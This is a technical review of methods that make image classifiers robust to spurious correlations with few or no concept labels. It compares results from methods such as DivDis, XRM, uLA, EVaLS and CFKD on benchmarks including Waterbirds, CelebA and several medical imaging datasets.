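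Two other studies varied the number of examples used for the correction itself. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) found that calibrating the classifier on a larger part of the Waterbirds validation set improved its group robustness. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights training examples using group-labelled reference images. With about 60 of these images instead of 599, it still reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The experiment left all other settings unchanged, so the method presumably still chose its settings using the other half of the validation set, about 600 labelled images, which is a much easier test than a total budget of 60 labels.

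The evidence favours using the labels for fitting when there are dozens of minority examples, and for choosing settings when there are only one or two, provided the candidate settings are already good. No experiment here keeps the method and the set of labels fixed while varying only how many labels go to each use, so the best split remains unknown.

### How a balanced selection set helps

Most of the Waterbirds results depend on a selection set that a real project would rarely have. Its backgrounds are balanced, so it has 133 waterbirds on land instead of the roughly 14 it would have otherwise. With 14, the standard error of the measured accuracy on this group would be 8.0 points instead of 2.6, assuming a true accuracy of 90%.

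The balanced validation set also helps methods that use no group labels. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on data with the training correlation but 50% on the balanced set, so unweighted average accuracy is enough to detect it. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also tested its method on Waterbirds without validation group labels, using average accuracy to choose the settings. The paper notes that the good result suggests this can work when the validation data resemble the test data.

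Someone still has to create that resemblance, which is harder with ordinary photographs than with pasted backgrounds. If the photographs had the same proportions as the training set, finding 133 waterbirds on land would require concept labels for about 11,400 randomly chosen photographs, more than twice the size of the training set. Labeling only the photographs of waterbirds would reduce the number to about 2,600.

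## Methods that use no concept labels at all

A method without concept labels has to infer from the inputs and task labels alone which feature is spurious. This is impossible in general. If every waterbird in the data is on water and every landbird is on land, the bird and the background predict the task label equally well, and nothing in the data shows which of them the classifier should ignore.

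The problem remains when one feature predicts better than the other. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained networks to sort coloured digits into two classes in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023). In one pair of datasets, the digit's shape agrees with the task label in 75% of the training images and its colour in 85%. In the first dataset, colour is spurious and agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images. In the second, shape is spurious and agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images. The pooled training data look the same in both datasets, so a method given only images and task labels has no basis for treating the two datasets differently. A second pair swaps the two training percentages. The table shows test accuracy (%).

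| Agreement in training (shape, colour) | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | XRM | Correct feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 85% | colour | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| 75%, 85% | shape | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| 85%, 75% | colour | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| 85%, 75% | shape | 75 | 40 | 75 |

XRM, the paper's own method, assumes that the spurious feature is the easier one to learn. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so XRM helps when colour is spurious and does harm when shape is spurious. The exact figures need some caution because no single classifier could score both 71% on the first test set and 57% on the second, so the trained networks must have differed even though their training data matched.

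### How a few labels can settle the question

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, learn both candidate classifiers and then use a few labels to choose between them. Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

1. Train one network with two output layers, called heads, that both predict the task label on the training data.
2. At the same time, run both heads on unlabelled images from the test distribution and penalise any statistical dependence between their predictions. This pushes the heads towards different features.
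3. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, ask for their task labels, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

Lee and colleagues removed all minority images from the Waterbirds training set, so the correlation was complete. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% for ordinary training, 47.1% for group DRO and 82.4% for DivDis with 16 labels. On this dataset and a similar version of CelebA, DivDis with four labels beat two methods, including Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), that used 128 labelled examples from the test distribution.

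So few labels are enough because they only have to decide between two classifiers. In a two-class task, exactly one head is right whenever the heads disagree. If the better head is right on 90% of those images, one label identifies it with 90% probability and three labels with 97%. Randomly chosen images are less informative. For N heads, Lee and colleagues prove that

2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best one with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next. With two heads and δ = 0.05, that is 35 labels for a gap of 50 points and 876 for a gap of 10.

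These are task labels, so DivDis needs no concept labels to fit or choose a head. But it needs unlabelled images that break the correlation. For Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues used the standard validation images, half of which break it. One of the heads must also have learned the right feature. In a test with four competing features, the best of four heads reached 53.4% accuracy on the hardest feature, where guessing gives 50% and 68.7% was possible. On the original CelebA benchmark, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of just 55.0%.

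### XRM, uLA and EVaLS

Three methods need no concept labels for training or selection. Each uses a biased model's mistakes instead.

XRM, short for *cross-risk minimisation*, deliberately makes its biased models worse:

1. Split the training set at random and train one network on each half.
2. During training, run each network on the other half as well. If it contradicts an image's label with confidence p, replace the label by its prediction with probability (p − 1/K)K/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With two classes and 90% confidence, this probability is 80%.
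3. Try several settings and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Divide each class into images that both networks classify correctly and images that at least one gets wrong. Do the same for the validation set.
5. Run group DRO on these estimated groups, and use them to choose its settings too.

Relabelling a waterbird on land as a landbird makes the networks rely even more on the background. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels belonged to the two minority groups. Pezeshki and colleagues support the selection rule in step 3 by showing that more changed labels were associated with higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but this check requires group labels. The rule could also treat annotation errors as minority examples, since methods for finding wrong labels use the same kind of confident mistake.

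Group DRO averaged 80.4% across the four standard benchmarks with XRM's estimated groups and 80.5% with the true groups. The estimated groups worked less well with subsampling, which scored 77.7% with them and 87.1% with the true groups on Waterbirds, and 44.6% and 71.1%, respectively, on CivilComments.

uLA, or *unsupervised logit adjustment*, comes from Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*. Its biased model is a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network, usually one pretrained on the same images without any labels. The final network then trains with adjusted scores:

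h_y(x) + η log p(y | b)

Here h_y(x) is the network's score for class y, b is the biased model's prediction, p(y | b) is the estimated share of class y among images with that prediction, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. If 95% of the images that the biased model classifies as waterbirds are waterbirds, the added term already favours that class by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. The network therefore gains little from learning the background and has to learn other features that separate the classes. At test time, uLA drops the added term.

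To choose settings on Waterbirds and CelebA, uLA groups the validation images by task label and the biased model's prediction, then uses the lowest group accuracy as its selection score. This doesn't work if the biased model is too accurate. A network trained in full on the task labels can fit every training image, which leaves few mistakes to learn from. On a set of corrupted photographs, the selection score had a correlation of 0.82 with test accuracy when the biased model was linear and 0.69 when it was fully trained.

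Tsirigotis and colleagues did use concept labels during development, to check that the image distortions in pretraining had not erased the concept. This made their test of uLA stricter, but someone without labels could not repeat the check.

Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested combinations of shape and colour that never occur in training or validation, so that concept labels could not help with model selection. The task was to recognise the shape of a coloured object held by a robot arm. When each of the six shapes appeared in only three of the six colours, uLA reached 80.5% average accuracy over all combinations, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training and 46.0% for group DRO. They attribute this gain to the pretraining, because the biased model did not recover the concept well on this task.

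*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents EVaLS, which retrains the last layer of an ordinarily trained network. EVaLS splits the validation set in half and, from one half, selects the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples in each class for the retraining. The high-loss examples include many from minority groups, while the low-loss examples come mostly from majority groups.

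EVaLS uses the other half to choose k. An existing method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), divides each class into two parts on which the original network behaves as differently as possible. EVaLS then keeps the value of k that gives the highest accuracy on the part where accuracy is lowest.

The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) for each method with the figure its paper gives for group DRO with true group labels.

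| Method | Waterbirds | Group DRO | CelebA | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM | 88.1 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| uLA | 86.1 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 88.9 |
| EVaLS | 88.4 | 91.4 | 85.3 | 88.9 |

XRM's lead on Waterbirds is partly due to a weaker group DRO baseline. Pezeshki and colleagues trained group DRO themselves, while the other two papers took higher figures from earlier work. EVaLS's Waterbirds result is weak evidence for picking examples by loss, because class-balanced retraining on the same balanced validation data reached 92.6%. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining reached only 73.7%, so picking examples by loss probably accounts for much of EVaLS's gain.

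Ghaznavi and colleagues do not apply the full EVaLS method to CivilComments or MultiNLI. On datasets with a strong spurious correlation, the minority share in the two inferred parts of a class differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points. The difference was 0.8 points in the rarer class of CivilComments and less than 2 points in two of the three MultiNLI classes. They needed group labels to measure this, so a user without labels would not know whether EVaLS suits a new dataset.

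### Methods from 2026

Many earlier methods find minority examples by stopping training early, but the right moment to stop is hard to identify without group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for them after training instead. The idea is that a network classifies most images by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its predictions on them more fragile. Kumar blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. Kumar then trains a second network, sampling flagged and unflagged images equally within each class.

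On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the sampling used true group labels. The table shows how many images the test flagged and how test accuracy changed in each group.

| Group | Training images flagged | Ordinary training | Flagged images resampled | True groups resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
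| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

About 39 of the flagged waterbirds are on land and about 37 are on water, so about half are real minority images. Only about 130 of 385 flagged landbirds are on water. This difference may be why accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land but by only 3.2 points for landbirds on water.

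The experiment covers one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not vary the amount of blur. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves large areas of colour, so it suits a spurious concept such as a background. It might work poorly if the concept were a small detail, because the blur would remove it.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, from June 2026, builds the estimated groups into the network. Its *neural classification tree* first trains an ordinary classifier, then splits each class into an easy branch for the images the classifier got right and a hard branch for the rest. The network then trains again to predict each image's branch, with one output per branch. The method can do this split up to twice, and the predicted class is the one the highest-scoring branch belongs to.

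The hard landbird branch captured 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard blond branch captured 73% of the blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, about three points below group DRO on both.

The method did less well on handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and eights are rare in training. It reached 93.7%, while DFR reached 97.1% and ordinary training 93.9%. The easy branch kept only 86% of the 5s, 6s, 7s and 9s. These digits are so much more common than eights that the other 14% could easily outnumber the eights in the hard branch.

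### Where the assumptions fail

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a network learns the spurious feature more slowly. Their SpuCoSun dataset has four classes of scene, each with a typical kind of object added to 98.5% of its training images. In the fast version, the typical object for recreational scenes is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so the network takes longer to learn them as a single feature.

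The study included three methods that infer groups for training: Just Train Twice (JTT), EIIL and SPARE, which clusters the network's early outputs. Worst-group accuracy was lower in the slow version than in the fast version for JTT (55.8% vs. 63.5%) and SPARE (62.2% vs. 66.3%), and slightly higher for EIIL (65.9% vs. 64.4%). Balancing the true groups gave 69.9% in the slow version and 64.4% in the fast one. The best inference method was 2 points ahead of true group balancing in the fast version and 4 points behind in the slow one.

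When the spurious feature takes longer to learn, the network already uses some of the real features early in training. It then classifies more minority images correctly, and the inference methods place those images in the majority.

Joshi and colleagues also compared datasets with different numbers of classes and groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%).

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Ordinary training | Best method that infers groups | Best method with group labels |
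|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0 | 64.9 | 70.1 |
| SpuCoSun, slow version | 4 | 16 | 29.3 | 65.9 | 69.9 |

Waterbirds is the only dataset where inferring the groups works as well as knowing them. On the other four, inferring them is 4 to 5 points worse, and this gap does not clearly grow with the number of groups. Accuracy tends to be lower on datasets with more classes and groups, even for methods with full labels, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

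This study used a group-labelled validation set to choose every method's settings, and a poor choice could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points. The gap could therefore be larger for someone with no labels. The study did not test XRM, uLA or EVaLS. XRM and EVaLS divide each class into only two parts, so on SpuCoSun they would have to merge the three minority groups in each class.

### What the first labels could add

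The most direct evidence on selection labels comes from EVaLS, because Ghaznavi and colleagues also tested an otherwise identical version that uses true group labels to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.4% without these labels and 89.4% with them. The corresponding figures were 85.3% and 84.6% on CelebA, and 82.1% and 83.5% on UrbanCars. These differences are within the variation between runs, so hundreds or thousands of selection labels added little once a suitable substitute was available.

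None of these studies varied the number of concept labels up from zero, so they do not show how much the first 20 or 50 labels would help. A rough comparison with the methods that estimate missing labels suggests a small gain on the standard benchmarks. PG-DRO reached 89.2% on Waterbirds with about 60 labels and 89.4% on CelebA with about 990, while XRM reached 88.1% and 89.1% with none. However, researchers developed the label-free methods on benchmarks with group labels and judged them by worst-group test accuracy. Those labels may have influenced design choices even though they are not counted.

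Labels for only one spurious concept can be misleading when there are several. Ghaznavi and colleagues compared methods on UrbanCars without annotating its second spurious concept. Group DRO and DFR, which used labels for the first concept, reached 73.1% and 79.6%, both lower than EVaLS, which used no concept labels.

A few labels may be most useful for checking a method's assumption. In the first pair of coloured-digit datasets, XRM scores 34 points higher than ordinary training when colour is spurious, but 28 points lower when shape is spurious. Among test images where shape and colour indicate different classes, the correct feature matches the task label 96% of the time if colour is spurious and 98% of the time if shape is. A single task label for such an image would therefore usually show which feature to ignore, provided the image comes from data in which the spurious correlation no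 longer holds.

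## Independent tests on scarce and medical data

Most published results come from researchers who test their own method with a large or balanced selection set. Delzer and Bender instead compared five methods on small datasets whose validation images have the same strong spurious correlation as the training images. Their study independently tests four of the methods, but not counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), because Bender and colleagues introduced CFKD in 2023 and both Delzer and Bender worked on a 2025 follow-up paper.

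### The datasets

| Dataset | Task | Spurious concept | Training images | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | dark or bright square | brightness of the background | 800 | 8 |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark | 800 | 8 |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | sex | 800 | 8 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue with or without breast cancer | hospital, visible as a colour cast | 800 | 8 |
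| Follicles | early or growing ovarian follicle | size of the follicle | 1,205 | 93 |

Delzer and Bender made two versions of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, the concept matches the task label in 98% of each class, which gives two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, only one class is skewed and the other has equal numbers of both concept values, so there is one minority group. Each minority group has only two validation images. Follicles is too small to resample, so they left its natural correlation unchanged.

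For each of these nine datasets, they trained one ResNet-18 from scratch and applied every correction to it. Their main measure is *average group accuracy*, the mean of the four group accuracies, which equals the out-of-distribution accuracy on a test set with equally large groups.

### How the five methods use labels

With eight images per group, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refit the last layer on a balanced set of only 32 images. Group DRO used the labels of all training images and adjusted the whole network.

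The other two label-dependent methods use a *concept activation vector*, a direction v in the network's internal activations that represents the spurious concept. One way to estimate v is to take the mean activations of images with the concept and subtract the mean activations of images without it. Using images from a single class avoids entanglement, but in the symmetric datasets one of the two means is then computed from eight images.

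P-ClArC, a form of concept removal, replaces the activations a at a chosen layer by

a − vvᵀ(a − a₀)

where v has length 1 and a₀ is the mean for images without the concept. Every image then has the same value along v. RR-ClArC leaves the activations in place and adds the penalty λ(gᵀv)² to the training loss, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to a. The penalty discourages the network from changing its output when the activations move along v.

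All four methods also used concept labels on the validation images to choose settings or stopping points. CFKD uses no concept labels and works as follows:

1. Train an image generator on the biased training data.
2. For each training and validation image, generate four slightly altered versions that change the network's prediction.
3. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, which class each altered image belongs to.
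4. If the teacher still sees the original class, add the altered image to the data with its original label.
5. Refit the last layer on the enlarged dataset, and choose the stopping point by how often the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

If a network relies on backgrounds, for example, the generator might turn a waterbird on water into a waterbird on land. The teacher would still label it a waterbird, so the dataset would gain a minority image.

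### Results with true concept labels

The table shows average group accuracy (%) on the test set.

| Dataset | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 68.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 51.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 59.4 |
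| Blond, symmetric | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 55.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 72.5 |
| Mean | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 64.7 |

CFKD had the highest mean, followed by the two methods that use a concept direction. With the same eight minority images per group, P-ClArC beat Group DRO by 17 points on symmetric Squares, where the concept is simple, but the two scored nearly the same on CelebA Blond, where the concept is a person's sex.

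The ranking is much less clear on the medical images. Over the two versions of Camelyon17 and Follicles, the five methods average between 76% and 79% accuracy. Their mean worst-group accuracy is 50% for CFKD, 51% for DFR and between 63% and 65% for the other three. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The settings were chosen for average rather than worst-group accuracy, but CFKD's overall lead still comes mainly from Squares and CelebA.

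DFR's results suggest how much the number of minority images matters. DFR gained 10.2 points on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group, but only 3.4 points on average on the eight datasets where it had eight images per group.

The design also put DFR at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender took its balanced set from images the network had already trained on, so that no method would get extra data. The network usually classified all 32 of these images correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. They also omitted the original method's ℓ1 penalty, which had helped on Waterbirds. On seven of the nine datasets, Group DRO also started from a network that had already fitted every training image. The lack of pretraining probably hurt both methods further, since 800 images may be too few to learn good task features from scratch.

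### Labels from explanation maps

Delzer and Bender then replaced the true concept labels with labels from *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy maps the features that contributed to the network's prediction. It then groups images with similar maps, and a person inspects each group to decide which concept value it represents.

SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. It failed on both versions of CelebA Blond, on asymmetric Smiling and on symmetric Camelyon17. On Blond it often grouped people by background colour, and on Camelyon17 it picked out images with a black bar across them. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional plot. They knew which concept they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same labels.

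The table shows how many points of average group accuracy each method gained or lost on the five usable datasets when SpRAy labels replaced true ones. The last column gives the mean change in worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Squares, symmetric | Squares, asymmetric | Smiling, symmetric | Camelyon17, asymmetric | Follicles | Mean | Mean, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 0.0 | −5.1 | −3.5 | −4.3 | −6.6 | −3.9 | −5.4 |
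| Group DRO | +2.9 | −0.3 | +3.3 | −4.0 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| P-ClArC | −2.5 | −9.0 | −1.3 | −5.0 | +1.7 | −3.2 | −10.9 |
| RR-ClArC | +7.2 | −2.0 | −11.7 | +0.7 | −11.0 | −3.4 | −9.3 |

These means understate the harm from missing labels because they leave out the four datasets where SpRAy failed. They are also very noisy. On Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, with only three of the 1,000 images mislabelled in the symmetric version and about seven in the asymmetric one, yet the results changed by between −9.0 and +7.2 points.

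Less accurate labels sometimes coincided with better results. On symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. Yet Group DRO reached 40.8% worst-group accuracy with these labels, compared with 4.8% with the true ones.

Delzer and Bender know of no broadly applicable alternative to SpRAy apart from manual annotation. However, they did not test methods such as BARACK or *Spread Spurious Attribute*, which estimate the missing labels from a few true ones. Manual annotation is also realistic at this scale. At five seconds per image, one person could label 1,000 images for a known concept in under an hour and a half. In these datasets, the shortage of minority images is a bigger obstacle than the time needed to label them.

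### Choosing settings with two minority images

In the study, having only two validation images per minority group affected the choice of settings. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC had its highest validation accuracy when it removed the concept at the first layer, but its highest test accuracy at the sixth.

For RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender compared the 20 settings with the highest validation accuracy. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the top-ranked setting scored 57.0% on the test set. The twelfth-ranked setting would have roughly matched the best model with true labels, which scored 68.7%. The SpRAy labels were therefore good enough for correcting the network, but not for choosing a setting that worked.

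Follicles has more validation images per group, but the problem remained. With true labels, P-ClArC reached 76.6% on Follicles, but it would have reached 81.1% with a different way of estimating v and all other settings unchanged. With SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC's validation accuracy had almost no relation to its test accuracy.

DFR and Group DRO had far fewer settings to search, so the search was less likely to select a model that got two images right by luck. Delzer and Bender suggest this explains Group DRO's steadier results. For a team with very few minority images, a method with one or two settings may be safer than one with higher best-case accuracy.

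The study has no repeated runs, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with another network or another eight minority images. Squares, Smiling and Camelyon17 have at least 400 test images per group, so their measurements are fairly precise for the networks tested. The Follicles test set has only about 150 images in total, and four of the five methods tie at a worst-group accuracy of 66.7%.

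### What CFKD needs instead of concept labels

CFKD still needs annotation, although it doesn't use concept labels. With four altered versions of each of 1,000 images, the teacher must make 4,000 judgements, while the other methods need 1,000 concept labels. Each judgement is a task label, which may require a specialist when the images show tissue samples. CFKD also took the most computing time of the five methods.

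With CFKD, the expert doesn't need to know the spurious concept in advance, because the altered images show what the network reacts to. CFKD also creates new minority images, which labelling the existing data can't do. Its stopping rule uses 800 judgements of altered validation images instead of two real images per minority group.

In the experiments, the teacher was a second network instead of a person, and it was trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size. CFKD therefore received information from balanced data that the other methods did not have. Someone with such a network could use it as the classifier. This is a bigger reason for caution than the authors' connection to CFKD, although the two are related because they chose the teacher. On the other hand, they ran CFKD mostly with default settings, searched many more settings for its closest competitors, and reported that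 CFKD failed on Camelyon17.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, a 2026 study of a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs, gives some support to the general idea. The spurious concept was the view from which the X-ray was taken. Adding altered X-rays to the training data reduced the classifier's reliance on the view without lowering its accuracy. The test used a different generator from the one that produced the altered training images, so the classifier could not score well just by learning one generator's artifacts.

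### Chest X-rays, eye scans and skin images

Other recent medical tests vary the strength of the correlation rather than the number of concept labels. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares rebalancing, which samples rare groups more often, with methods that split the embedding into a task part and a concept part. A penalty on the statistical dependence between the two parts is meant to keep the concept out of the task part.

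In one dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the spurious concept was the patient's sex. In the other, it was to detect deposits in the retina, and the concept was an artificial image distortion. The task and concept labels matched in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the test images. The table shows the AUC (%) for ranking images with the disease above those without it.

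| Method | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 90 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 49 | 88 |
| Distance-correlation penalty and rebalancing | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 85 | 97 |

On the X-rays, the distance-correlation penalty barely helped until the researchers also rebalanced the groups. One likely reason is that when the disease and sex labels are correlated, accurate predictions of them must be too, so the penalty discourages accurate predictions. Rebalancing removes that conflict. The mutual-information penalty worked without rebalancing, but training with it on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the combined method.

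All these methods had a concept label for every image. That is realistic for a concept such as sex, which is usually in the patient's record. Medical devices and image artefacts are less likely to be recorded.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, replaced concept labels with a small set of clean images. They trained a teacher network on a fifth of the data, which did not contain the spurious concept, and then trained a second network on the rest while making its predictions match the teacher's at several layers. They tested this on 2,914 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious concept was a small square added to the image.

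The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between how often the classifier detected the disease when the square agreed with the training correlation and when it did not.

| Method | 75% match | 85% match | 95% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.7 | 73.5 | 91.2 |
| Group DRO | 32.9 | 62.4 | 97.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 26.1 | 53.3 | 94.6 |
| Clean teacher | 12.7 | 10.6 | 8.9 |

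Group DRO and Just Train Twice helped at the weaker correlations but not at 95%. On skin images with the same square, they reduced the gap at 95% only from 86 to about 80 points. Boland and colleagues, who were also testing their own method, used the recommended settings for both without tuning, so better settings might have helped.

Someone also has to check that each image in the clean set lacks the spurious concept. The set is a fifth of the X-rays, or about 580 images. If half of all images contained the concept, finding 580 clean ones would mean checking about 1,160. The experiment needed no such checking because the researchers added the squares themselves.

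*MEDebiaser* (2025) compares few annotations with many, and random annotations with focused ones, on chest X-rays. But its annotations correct which parts of an image the model attends to, so they can't be converted into a number of concept labels.

### Predicting which method suits a dataset

The best method differs between datasets, and small validation sets can't reliably identify it, so another option is to choose the method before training. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a model to make this choice from a description of the dataset. The description includes the number of examples, the strength of the spurious correlation, the balance of the classes and concept values, and how easily the embedding separates the concept values compared with the task classes.

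The candidate methods were ordinary training, group DRO, oversampling of rare groups, subsampling and logit adjustment, which makes the classifier separate rare groups by a wider margin. To train the selector, Jiang and Teney created hundreds of small datasets from CelebA with 200, 500 or 1,000 training images and ran all five methods on each. They then tested the selector on new datasets from CelebA and from MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table gives mean worst-group accuracy (%) for last layers fitted on a pretrained ResNet-18.

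| Choice of method | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary training | 42.2 | 52.9 |
| Always group DRO | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| Always oversampling | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| Always logit adjustment | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| Always subsampling | 50.2 | 59.9 |
| Selector's choice | 52.3 | 61.0 |
| Best method for each dataset | 55.1 | 63.6 |

The selector was only one to two points better than always subsampling, but it was trained without any MetaShift data, so what it learned from faces carried over to animals. Even a perfect choice would have added only about three more points.

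A simplified, readable version of the selector favours subsampling when the correlation is strong and the dataset is not too small, and logit adjustment when the correlation is strong but examples are few. For weak correlations, it recommends ordinary training or oversampling. Delzer and Bender did not test logit adjustment, which would be a natural candidate for their datasets under these rules.

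Describing a dataset takes far fewer concept labels than correcting a classifier. With 200 random labels, the standard error of an estimated 95% match rate is 1.5 percentage points. But to correct the classifier, four of the five candidate methods need a group label, true or estimated, for every training example. Jiang and Teney did not include concept removal among the candidates, and they have not yet tested the selector on datasets whose correlations arose naturally in use.
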